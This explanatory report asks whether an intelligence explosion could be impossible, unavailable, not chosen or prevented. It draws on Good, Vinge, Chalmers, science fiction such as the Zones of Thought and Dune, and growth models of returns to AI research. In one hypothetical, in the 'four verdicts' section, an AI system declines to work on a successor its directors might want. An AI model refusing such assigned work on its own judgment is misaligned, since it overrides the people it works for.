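# Whether an Intelligence Explosion Can Be Impossible, Unavailable or Prevented

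## What an intelligence explosion is and what could stop one

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which are in turn better at AI research, so that AI capability grows faster and faster, far beyond what human researchers would have achieved. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. Researchers still disagree about whether one will happen, and those who doubt it give different reasons. Some think intelligence has a ceiling. Others expect the research to run short of computer chips or easy discoveries. Still others think an explosion could happen but that governments, companies or the AI systems themselves will prevent it.

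### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only three sentences for the argument. In steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
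4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people ever need to make.

The opening steps mostly unpack a definition. Good applies "unquestionably" to step 4, the move from better designers to an explosion, and almost all of the current dispute is about that step. As Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good only implies that the process repeats, with one machine building a second, the second building a third, and so on. For that series to become an explosion, the improvements must not dwindle from one machine to the next, the rounds must not keep getting longer, the materials must last, and somebody must keep doing the work. Good's three sentences contain no argument for any of this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026),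 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote his "unquestionably" and answer that the explosion may not follow, either because ideas become harder to find or because the process runs short of something it needs.

Good had already used the word "unquestionably" in an earlier version of the argument. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, then a "baby Newton" for a small percentage more. People would teach this last machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, and an explosive development in science would "unquestionably" follow. Good took for granted that the step from lizard to baby was the expensive one and that the later steps were cheap. If costs rise steeply again somewhere above Newton's level, the process would produce one very good machine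 but no explosion.

### Vinge's singularity

People often use "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the term its best-known definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He expected technology to create entities with greater than human intelligence, and he called that event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". John von Neumann had already used the word for technical progress in general, but Vinge thought superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Without it, he foresaw only a glut of technical riches.

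An intelligence explosion is a process in AI research, while a singularity is a break in history beyond which prediction fails. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) links the terms in a causal chain. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly help to make better AI systems, is the mechanism, the explosion is the process, and the singularity is the end state. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, splits the hypothesis into a quantity, a claim that its growth accelerates, and a claim that the acceleration leads to a discontinuity in human history. Of these parts, only the discontinuity distinguishes a singularity from an intelligence explosion.

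A singularity and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and improvements to human biology. A singularity by the biological route would not need AI researchers made of software, and Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than AI. An explosion whose gains stayed inside AI research, meanwhile, might leave the rest of life fairly predictable for some time. Vinge is not entirely consistent in how he uses the term "singularity". In one place he calls superhumanity its essence, and a few pages later he says the same of the "intellectual runaway".

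### Chalmers's argument and his obstacles

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that an opponent can see which premise to deny. David Chalmers is a philosopher, and by "singularity" he means Good's explosion, so his "obstacles to the singularity" are obstacles to an explosion. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

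1. AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the qualifier "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent an explosion as a defeater, because that would make the argument almost trivial.

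He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should manage it too. The second premise relies on an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is very likely extendible, but biological reproduction, which makes human-level intelligence every day, is not obviously so.

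The third premise is Good's argument in the form of an induction. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, and let δ be the difference between them. If AI₁ can build an AI₂ that is better by at least δ, AI₂ can build an AI₃ that is better by at least δ again, and so on, enough rounds lead to AI++. Chalmers also gives a reason, which Good does not, why the machine should be able to build something better than itself. People built the machine, so a better designer than people can build a better machine.

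The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the total gain after 49 generations is more than a hundredfold. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail, a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. This series can continue forever, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. In both series, each machine builds a better one, as Good's step 3 requires.

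Chalmers finds the thesis somewhat plausible because the difference between Alan Turing and an average human is small on the scale of possible minds, yet Turing's designs led to the computer while the average human's led to nothing important. This is weak evidence, because it concerns a single step up in talent, whereas the thesis is about how the gains change over many steps, and because Turing was working on a problem that nobody had yet studied thoroughly. Chalmers also acknowledges that for any scale of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that agree with ordinary judgements of intelligence. That restriction is reasonable, but it does not give "proportionate" a unit, and nobody can test the thesis until someone chooses one.

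Chalmers does make the argument less demanding in other ways. The thesis has to hold only for as many rounds as it takes to reach AI++, and only for one type of system. The argument needs only some capacity G, such as programming ability, that amplifies itself, and some capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, that rises with G, so intelligence doesn't have to be a single thing. He summarizes this as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", and derives his obstacles from the ways each of the three conditions could fail.

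Three structural obstacles could prevent self-amplification: humans may already be near an upper limit of intelligence, they may not be clever enough to build anything cleverer than themselves, or the returns may diminish. Correlation obstacles arise when the self-amplifying capacity grows but other interesting capacities do not grow with it. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which are either situational (disasters, resource shortages) or motivational (disinclination, active prevention). Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to stop an explosion.

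Fewer people share that last judgement than one might expect. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) groups critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion by their objections: doubtful growth assumptions, bottlenecks, limits on the feasibility of recursive self-improvement, and the way people argue for catastrophic risk. None of these objections is that people might want to stop.

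### Four verdicts that people confuse

A hypothetical laboratory has two hundred researchers, a hall full of computer chips and an AI system that has just surpassed the whole staff at AI research. Five years later, no intelligence explosion has occurred. This could have happened for several reasons.

An intelligence explosion is impossible if each improvement makes the next so much harder to find that the gains die away in any laboratory, even one that buys more chips, hires more people and starts again with other designs. An explosion is unavailable if it is possible in principle but out of reach under the given conditions. For example, an AI system might have plenty of good ideas, but each idea needs a large experiment and the data center has room for only a few at a time. In a much larger data center, the same system would set off an explosion.

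Or suppose that the hall is large enough and the process would run, so an explosion is possible. It is not chosen if the directors prefer to rent the system out to drug companies, or if the system itself declines to work on a successor. It is prevented if the directors want it and the system is willing, but a government inspector has locked the hall.

The laboratory looks the same from outside in all four cases, so the absence of an explosion does not favour one verdict over another. Good wrote, in a line that Vinge quotes, that somebody would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which shows that the machine was unavailable with twentieth-century means. It does not show what would follow once the machine existed.

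The verdicts also differ in how long they last and what would overturn them. "Impossible anywhere" covers every design and every quantity of inputs, so one counterexample would refute it. "Unavailable" holds until conditions change, which for chips may take a few years. "Not chosen" holds only if everyone who could choose an intelligence explosion decides against it. "Prevented" lasts only as long as enforcement works, and Vinge thought it would not work at all because he expected competition to defeat any law.

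Vinge's account of how the singularity might fail to arrive shows how easily the verdicts are confused. He mentions Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine minds alongside the conjecture that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, which would have left the hardware of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. If either is right, he writes, we might never see a singularity. But a shortage of hardware is a case of "unavailable". Even Penrose's objection does not establish "impossible anywhere", because, as Chalmers notes, Penrose holds that the brain relies on certain quantum processes, and people might build artificial systems that use the same ones.

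Chalmers's classes do not match the four verdicts one for one:

| Obstacle | Chalmers's class | Verdict if the obstacle is real |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence has an upper limit near the human level | Structural | Impossible anywhere |
| Humans cannot build anything cleverer than themselves | Structural | Unavailable to humans |
| Each gain leads to a smaller one | Structural | Impossible if true of every method, otherwise unavailable |
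| The growing ability does not bring others with it | Correlation | None of the four: growth runs away, but only in a narrow field |
| Disaster, or too little energy or money | Situational | Unavailable |
| People or AI systems do not want to continue | Motivational | Possible but not chosen |
| Someone stops those who do want to | Motivational | Possible but prevented |

Shortages are hard to classify. Chalmers admits in a footnote that we can say either that circumstances keep a laboratory without resources from using its capacity or that it never had the capacity. The choice of description doesn't affect the verdict, since more resources would change the outcome either way.

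Scepticism about an intelligence explosion is often mistaken for the claim that one is impossible. Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible growth assumptions and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the case for scepticism. If he is right, people lack good reason to expect an explosion, but he would not have shown that one is impossible.

### The feedback loop and its vocabulary

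Chalmers left intelligence without a unit. Economists who model AI research have mostly gone round the problem by measuring something else, and their version of Good's argument is a loop:

AI capability → research effort → algorithmic efficiency → AI capability

In the imagined laboratory, AI capability is what the current system can do. A more capable system adds more to the research effort, which is the work that people and machines together put into finding better methods. Their discoveries raise algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little compute (computing power) is needed to reach a given level of capability. Efficiency doubles when the compute needed halves. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings.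 With higher efficiency, the laboratory can train a more capable model on the same chips, and the next round begins. Generation time is the time one round takes.

Better methods can help the next round of AI research by making AI systems more capable or more efficient to run. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much work it does per unit of compute. Raising efficiency is like hiring more researchers rather than more talented ones. Many models treat the two as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer-science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord makes a related complaint that a model in which only efficiency grows describes an efficiency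 explosion, and that nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion.

The strength of each arrow is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. Suppose that 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes the next model 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capability speeds up the discovery of new improvements by 0.8%. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along the loop, so in this example 1% more efficiency speeds up further improvement by 0.4%. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. Whether the 0.4% is enough to produce it depends on how quickly discoveries become harder to make. A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits progress however much of the other inputs the laboratory has, and it can weaken an arrow that was strong at the start.

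Recursive self-improvement does not require a program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it as something that a mix of AI agents, people, automated tests and machinery can carry out, provided that each cycle adds to the capacity for further improvement. Ord applies the term even where humans still do almost all the work and where the gains soon fizzle out. In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement already exists, but that does not settle whether an explosion will follow. The transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI is called take-off.

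Some economists define "intelligence explosion" more strictly. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for singular growth, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. An old example of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, which Chalmers quotes, shows how a model can produce this. If AI researchers take two years to double their own speed, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

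This report uses the wider definition given at the start, under which growth need not approach infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and Chalmers observes that known physics rules one out. Under the strict definition, which requires growth to approach infinity, an intelligence explosion would therefore be impossible for a reason unrelated to AI research, even if machines came to surpass people a millionfold. The definition also affects which growth patterns count. In Tadepalli's model, self-sustaining acceleration and singular growth occur under the same conditions, but Ord gives equations whose solutions outgrow every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

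## Fictional worlds in which a singularity cannot happen

The idea of the singularity made Vinge's own novels harder to write, because an author can describe a superhuman mind from the outside but cannot supply its thoughts. Writers of hard science fiction extrapolate from present technology to keep their futures consistent with known science. Vinge (1993) reported in *Technological Singularity* that these writers increasingly ran into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it soon, and even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to a time after humans.

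In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge said the idea of a singularity had created a conflict in his own books. He liked both hard science fiction and grand histories with interstellar empires, but he thought such empires would probably arise only after the human era, and neither he nor his readers were posthuman. He could often see other authors working around the same difficulty by writing worlds in which superhuman intelligences had not appeared, or were kept offstage or held in check. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told a computing conference that many hard science fiction writers now felt obliged to deal with the singularity, "if only to explain why they can keep it at least partially offstage".

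All these explanations are stipulations. The author needs a world without superhuman minds and picks a premise that rules them out. Some authors change the laws of physics, others change the course of events, and others have people ban the machines.

### Changed physics: the Zones of Thought

Vinge's best-known solution appears in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and its prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999). In these novels, the galaxy has four concentric regions called the Zones of Thought. Physical law limits minds and machines in each region, and the limits loosen with distance from the galactic core.

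| Zone | Minds | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths, around the core | Only minimal intelligence | A human crew that strays in can no longer operate its ship |
| Slow Zone, which contains Earth | Human intelligence, but nothing better | Limited automation, no true AI, nothing faster than light |
| Beyond | AI of at least human level | Faster-than-light travel and anti-gravity |
| Transcend | Godlike superintelligence | Beyond the understanding of anyone in the other Zones |

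Readers disagree about how intelligent AI can become in the Beyond. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* places superhuman AIs there, while the novelist Jo Walton (Walton (2011), in *A Finite Future*) and *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* put the limit at human-equivalent AI. All three place godlike minds in the Transcend.

A singularity is therefore possible in Vinge's galaxy but unavailable in the Slow Zone, because it depends on location. Its availability can change quickly. At the end of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a device pushes the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light years, and thousands of civilizations that depended on the Beyond's technology crash because their machines stop working, even though their people have lost no knowledge.

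The verdict also depends on where the Zones came from, which the characters can only guess. Walton takes them to be the work of superhuman intelligences. In *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, a 2024 obituary in Noahpinion, Noah Smith finds hints that some distant godlike power maintains the cap on intelligence. A singularity in the Slow Zone is being prevented only if someone is responsible for the cap, but the inhabitants would have the same experience if the Zones were natural.

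Vinge told Blaschke that he valued the Zones as "a very tunable restriction on progress". By moving the action towards the core or away from it, he could choose how much technology a scene allowed. In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens, it will be "very obvious"*, he explained that the Zones make the singularity spatial instead of temporal, with each Zone as a different stage. Ordinary people can then live at a distance from superhuman minds, which they could not do if the stages followed one another in time. Vinge says in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* that he had worked out most of this background by the winter of 1987–88, so the workaround predates the 1993 essay.

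Vinge did not offer the Zones as a theory about the real galaxy. They were "just a fiction to make these stories possible", he said in an interview for a science fiction convention (McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*). In the Gizmodo interview he called their basis a magical assumption and added, "I think in reality we're all in the Slow Zone." He probably meant that physics does not improve further out, not that a singularity cannot happen here, because he had told McCauley that the singularity was "on track". Walton also quotes an interview from about 2011 in which he said he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2030, barring catastrophes.

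### What the inhabitants of the Slow Zone can infer

All of *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place in the Slow Zone, among people who have never heard of Zones. Their civilization is many thousands of years old, and traders in slower-than-light ships hold it together. Its people speak of the Failed Dreams, which include AI, faster-than-light travel and really good life extension. Walton writes in Reactor's *A Deepness in the Sky, the Tragical History of Pham Nuwen* (2008) that these kept receding as people chased them. The ships run on many layers of ancient software, and "programmer-archaeologists" make a living by searching it for code that already does what they need.

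It seems reasonable for such people to conclude that AI is impossible. How strongly the evidence supports them depends on the alternative they consider. If AI were possible in the Slow Zone but hard, with a 5% chance of success in any century, the probability of fifty centuries of failure would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so such a record would count heavily against this hypothesis. With a 1% chance per century, the probability would be about 60%, and the same record would be weak evidence against it. The civilizations also inherit each other's software and ideas, so their failures are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than the number of attempts suggests.

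The traders cannot learn from failed attempts whether AI is impossible everywhere or only in the Slow Zone, where they live, because both hypotheses predict that every attempt there will fail. More failures therefore leave the relative odds of the two hypotheses unchanged. To tell them apart, somebody would have to carry a machine across a zone boundary and see whether it changed. The traders have never been outside the Slow Zone, but the crew of the starship *Out of Band II* can make this observation, because their ship comes from the Beyond and loses much of its automation when it sinks towards the core.

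The human visitors' one clue is that the aliens' planet has deposits of an anti-gravity substance, which should not exist according to everything the humans know. This is good evidence that the rules they know are incomplete, but they cannot learn from it where better rules apply. Pham Nuwen, the novel's hero, guesses that the secret lies at the bright core of the galaxy and plans to go there. Readers of the earlier book know he will be heading for the Unthinking Depths. Walton regards this as the tragedy around the book's happy ending.

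Vinge gave a second explanation for the same society that does not involve Zones. His 2005 talk included a scenario, "Legacy Software Forever", in which hardware stops improving because hardware designers run out of inventiveness or because programmers cannot manage complexity beyond a certain limit. For fiction on this theme he recommended *A Deepness in the Sky*, which he described as taking place thousands of years after hardware and software reach equilibrium. The characters' experience fits this explanation equally well. From their archives, they could not rule out altered physics, deliberate sabotage by gods or the limits of human programmers as the cause of the Failed Dreams.

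### Changed circumstances and prohibitions

The other workaround Vinge described to Blaschke was a disaster big enough to throw civilization back to a lower technological level. The survivors then live with a mixture of old and new technology that an author can describe. This kind of premise changes neither physics nor the human mind, so it can only delay a singularity.

*The Peace War* (1984) is a story about such a delay. In Smith's summary, a group of university administrators invent the "bobble", a bubble in which time stands still, and use it to take over the world. They try to stifle innovation, but independent inventors keep working and eventually defeat them. In *Superhuman Imagination*, a Reason interview from about 2007, Vinge said that the singularity is present in this book, "but far offstage". In the sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people who used bobbles to skip ahead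 millions of years find that the rest of humanity has evolved and abandoned the Earth. A singularity was available in this world all along, but it came after the first book, and the characters of the second missed it. Smith observes that Vinge separates these characters from the singularity in time, whereas the Zones separate characters from it in space.

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) has no computers because thinking machines are banned. Reason names the series among the older epics in which people much like us live thousands of years from now. The ban dates from the Butlerian Jihad, a crusade against thinking machines that ended some ten thousand years before the story begins. A religious commandment still forbids anyone to make a machine in the likeness of a human mind, so Mentats, people who train themselves to calculate and analyse like computers, do the work instead. The physics of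 *Dune* allows thinking machines, since people once had them and destroyed them. A singularity is therefore possible, but the ban prevents it, or those who believe in the commandment choose not to pursue it.

For this to work, the commandment has to hold on every inhabited world for ten thousand years. Vinge did not think that real governments could manage anything similar. He told *Reason* that, short of blowing up the world, they would have a very hard time blocking the singularity, and that they are not the reason it is absent from *A Deepness in the Sky*. He thought competition would defeat any ban. Herbert avoids this problem by making the ban an article of faith that the rival powers broadly share. His novel shows how much shared conviction he thought he needed to make a ban believable, but not that a real one would hold.

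*The Peace War* and *Dune* make opposite assumptions about inventors. In Smith's reading of *The Peace War*, new technology arises on its own from talented tinkerers in garages, so suppression fails. In *Dune*, hardly anyone with power wants to work on the forbidden technology. Readers who already believe that competition defeats every ban will find Vinge's plot more realistic, but the plot is not evidence for that belief. Vinge himself later moved away from the idea of garage inventors. In *A Deepness in the Sky*, his brilliant inventors depend on military funding and support.

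### Vinge's future without a singularity

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a February 2007 talk in a series on long-term thinking, Vinge (2007) set aside the Zones, bobbles and tyrants of his fiction and asked what would follow if the singularity never arrived. The most plausible explanation he could offer for this was that we never work out how to "do the software". He also assumed that nobody ever invents faster-than-light travel.

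In Vinge's scenario, software projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise the failures. Customers who cannot use better chips want fewer of them, so manufacturers slow their plans to improve them. Moore's Law, the observation that chips double in computing power every 18 months to two years, then fails even though no physical barrier may be in sight. Materials science, which needed each new generation of computers, eventually stagnates too. By this time few people are surprised that strong AI has not appeared. Vinge imagines elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking where the singularity is. He calls the period the Age of Failed Dreams, the name he had given to the lost hopes of his traders.

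This feedback loop is like the one in the first section, but it runs downwards. Weak software reduces the demand for hardware, and weak hardware then holds back the research that might have led to something better. The 1993 essay contained a simpler version, in which hardware levels off because people cannot automate the design work needed to improve it further. In the 2005 talk, Vinge also proposed a half-serious "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Ten doublings of hardware, roughly a thousandfold increase, would then bring only ten equal steps of improvement, so exponential progress in chips would become linear progress in what they can do.

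When Reason asked Vinge what might prevent a singularity, he ranked physical disaster as most likely, above all nuclear war between states. He thought it less likely that we would never figure out how to connect the parts, however powerful the hardware, though he believed most thoughtful scepticism came down to this. He gave the lowest ranking to the conjecture about the computing power of single neurons, which could mean a much longer wait for adequate hardware. Only the failure to connect the parts might amount to more than bad luck or delay, and even that would show only that the task is beyond human designers, rather than impossible.

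In his 2007 talk, Vinge offered three scenarios for the centuries after the Age of Failed Dreams. He drew each as a curve relating technology to population size, with no time axis, so that tens of thousands of years fit into one diagram.

- **A Return to MADness.** MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the nuclear strategy of the Cold War. States return to it, environmental stress makes it more dangerous, and a single "bad afternoon" destroys civilization. Vinge thought people had forgotten how narrow the escape of 1970 to 1990 was.
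- **The Golden Age.** Population declines peacefully until everyone has a high standard of living, and people have thousands of years to catch up on the insights that a faster age had missed. In the very long run both population and technological power rise again.
- **The Wheel of Time.** Disasters repeatedly knock civilization down and it recovers. Nobody knows how deep the falls would be or how long they would last, and the worst could kill everyone.

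Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age, and *A Deepness in the Sky* is one of the few works he could cite as an example of it. In the background of that novel, whole civilizations perish because they have advanced as far as they can and operate with no slack. In the *Gizmodo* interview, he said that collapse happens so often in the Slow Zone that hobbyists have spent thousands of years studying the quickest way back from medieval technology to spaceflight. In the talk, he advised building self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would improve humanity's chances of survival and let separate societies learn from each other's mistakes.

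Even in the Golden Age, superhuman minds could eventually emerge. Vinge thought it reasonable that after 20,000 or 50,000 years the species would slowly have become something greater, without the sudden runaway of a singularity.

He also warned readers who came across the talk out of context that he still regarded the singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". This ranks the singularity above the other futures that humanity survives, but it does not put the chance above one half, and it would hold even if a catastrophe were the most likely outcome. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has a few years left.

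### What a premise can establish

In a comment on Walton's 2008 review on Reactor, a reader argued that Vinge must believe a world without a singularity is compatible with everything we know, because Earth is in the Slow Zone, where a singularity is impossible. The reader added that Vinge could just as easily have made it impossible everywhere. Another reader replied that the real galaxy has no Zones, so Vinge's version of Earth's neighbourhood may have restrictions that the actual one lacks. The books never explain why AI is impossible in the Slow Zone.

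Vinge's Zones show that a world can coherently have starships, brilliant engineers, vast archives and thousands of years of effort without a singularity. This is a useful check on the assumption that very advanced technology must include superhuman minds. But a novel is coherent only in the details that its author fills in, and Vinge does not explain the hardest one, which is how the Slow Zone lets a human brain work but stops any machine from matching it. If the brain is a machine that people could emulate, as Chalmers argues, the Zone would have to impair the copy but not the original. No ordinary limit on energy or speed obviously does that, although real physics may impose limits of its own.

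The first reader could have made a better case from the 2007 talk, where the singularity fails to happen without any change to physics, because people never learn to write the software. As far as anyone could tell in 2007, this was a possible future, and in that sense his conclusion stands. But the premise is demanding, because failure at AI software completely closes only one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. The other three would also have to fail, or stop short of a runaway, for as long as anyone has the means to try. A single disaster can postpone all four at once, but the survivors may rebuild and try again.

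These stories are not evidence that we live in such a world. An author who needs characters with human-level intelligence will invent something like the Slow Zone whether or not a real singularity is possible, so the book's existence should not change anyone's estimate of whether one is. Vinge wrote it while expecting a singularity within a few decades. For the same reason, stories that depict an intelligence explosion are not evidence that one will happen.

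A well-made premise can provide a list of things to look for. In 2005, Vinge advised his audience to work out several scenarios for the future, rather than bet on one, and to watch for the symptoms of each. Walton lists automatic translation of natural language among the things the people of *A Deepness in the Sky* will never have, but ordinary software now does it. That removes one item from the Failed Dreams without showing that the others will be achieved. The symptoms in the 2007 talk make a better test because they concern causes. If demand for advanced chips fell because nobody could write software worth running on them, while physics still allowed better chips, Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams would begin to look like a forecast.

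## Diminishing returns to AI research

In most fields, discoveries get harder over time because researchers make the easy ones first. Chalmers thought this was perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. But an AI system that does AI research adds to the research effort each time it improves. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the effort grows faster than the difficulty. Economists have a model that reduces this comparison to one number, which several groups have tried to estimate.

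### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones proposed the model in 1995 to explain technological growth in general. In Ord's notation, its central equation is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI research, A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The two exponents describe how returns diminish as research expands.

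- **λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort.** It is at most 1. Two teams may chase the same idea, so doubling the staff less than doubles the output. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers produce 2^0.7, or about 1.62, times as much.
- **β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.** If β were zero, a fixed staff would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes the next doubling take the same staff 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as long.

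With any β above zero, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to a growing population, which kept increasing the number of researchers.

AI changes the equation because software improvements can themselves supply researchers. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, C. When efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research work, so L = C·A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

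dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, which means that the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than 1. When effort grows steadily, each doubling of cumulative effort brings r doublings of efficiency. Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 but Ord's r is 1.2. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when growth accelerates, but a reader who confuses them will misjudge how much it accelerates.

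With these two values, each doubling of efficiency makes the AI workforce 1.62 times as productive and the work 1.41 times as hard. Each doubling therefore takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the values are swapped, it takes 1.15 times as long. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 (r = 1.4) | λ = 0.5, β = 0.7 (r = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
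| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 35 months | 10 years |
| Time to a millionfold gain | 43 months | 50 years |
| Long run | Infinite after about 46 months | Grows forever, but ever more slowly in percentage terms |

Slowing growth can still produce large gains. A thousandfold gain in ten years is somewhat slower than the 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues report for 2019 to 2026, when human researchers had more staff and chips each year. A laboratory with r = 0.71 would keep improving its systems for decades without an intelligence explosion.

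The step L = C·A makes the strong assumption that 1% more efficiency always means 1% more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues allow this link to be weaker. In their more general condition, acceleration is self-sustaining only if the elasticities around the loop from efficiency to capability and back multiply to more than β. In the example in the first section they multiplied to 0.4, which is enough only if β is below 0.4.

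Cunningham and colleagues also write that studies of past software progress find the condition unmet "without additional feedback loops". Without those loops, human researchers do all the work and the exponent on A is just 1−β, which is below 1 if ideas get any harder to find. The finding confirms that β is above zero but doesn't show whether λ is larger than β, so it is not evidence against an explosion.

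### Estimates of the returns to research

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research different parts of the economy need to sustain their progress. Their figures for the United States economy as a whole imply an r of about 0.32, according to *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* by Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI. At that value, doubling cumulative research effort raises productivity by only about a quarter. Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation.

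Computer chips are very different. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so chipmakers needed 18 times the effort to keep up the pace of Moore's law. This is a clear case of diminishing returns, and sceptics often cite it, but the returns were still far above the threshold. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort doubled just over four times, which gives an r of about 5. This doesn't make a chip-driven explosion likely, because better chips also need new factories and a lot of money, but it does mean that evidence of falling research productivity can't replace an estimate of r.

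For AI, the relevant figure is r for software. The best data come from a study of Stockfish, one of the strongest open-source chess engines, by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), whose results Epoch AI summarizes. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update improves its playing strength. The study measured efficiency by converting these gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement. It measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The central estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold of 1, but if the errors are normally distributed, there is a roughly 13% chance that the true value is above it.

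Erdil and colleagues also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), linear programming, and SAT solvers (programs that solve a type of logic problem). Their median estimate of r was above 1 in all four areas, though none of these results was statistically significant. Each estimate relies on a single observation, the average rate of efficiency growth over several years. They compared this rate with growth in the number of people publishing on the subject. If the field also borrowed more and more ideas from people outside that count, research effort grew faster than they assumed, and r is lower than their estimate.

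Some of these numbers also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The condition L = C·A concerns how much research a given set of chips can do, which depends on how efficiently systems run. The computer vision data measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples a system needs. Epoch AI gives most weight to Stockfish and concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is possible but that the evidence for it is not strong. One of its reasons is that software and hardware have improved together. If researchers found better methods partly because they could run larger experiments, some of the gains attributed to researchers in these estimates came from the chips.

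Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reached a more favourable judgement from similar evidence, and thought r was more likely than not to exceed 1. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds because both sides have central estimates near that threshold, with wide errors, so modest differences in how they weigh the data put them on opposite sides of it.

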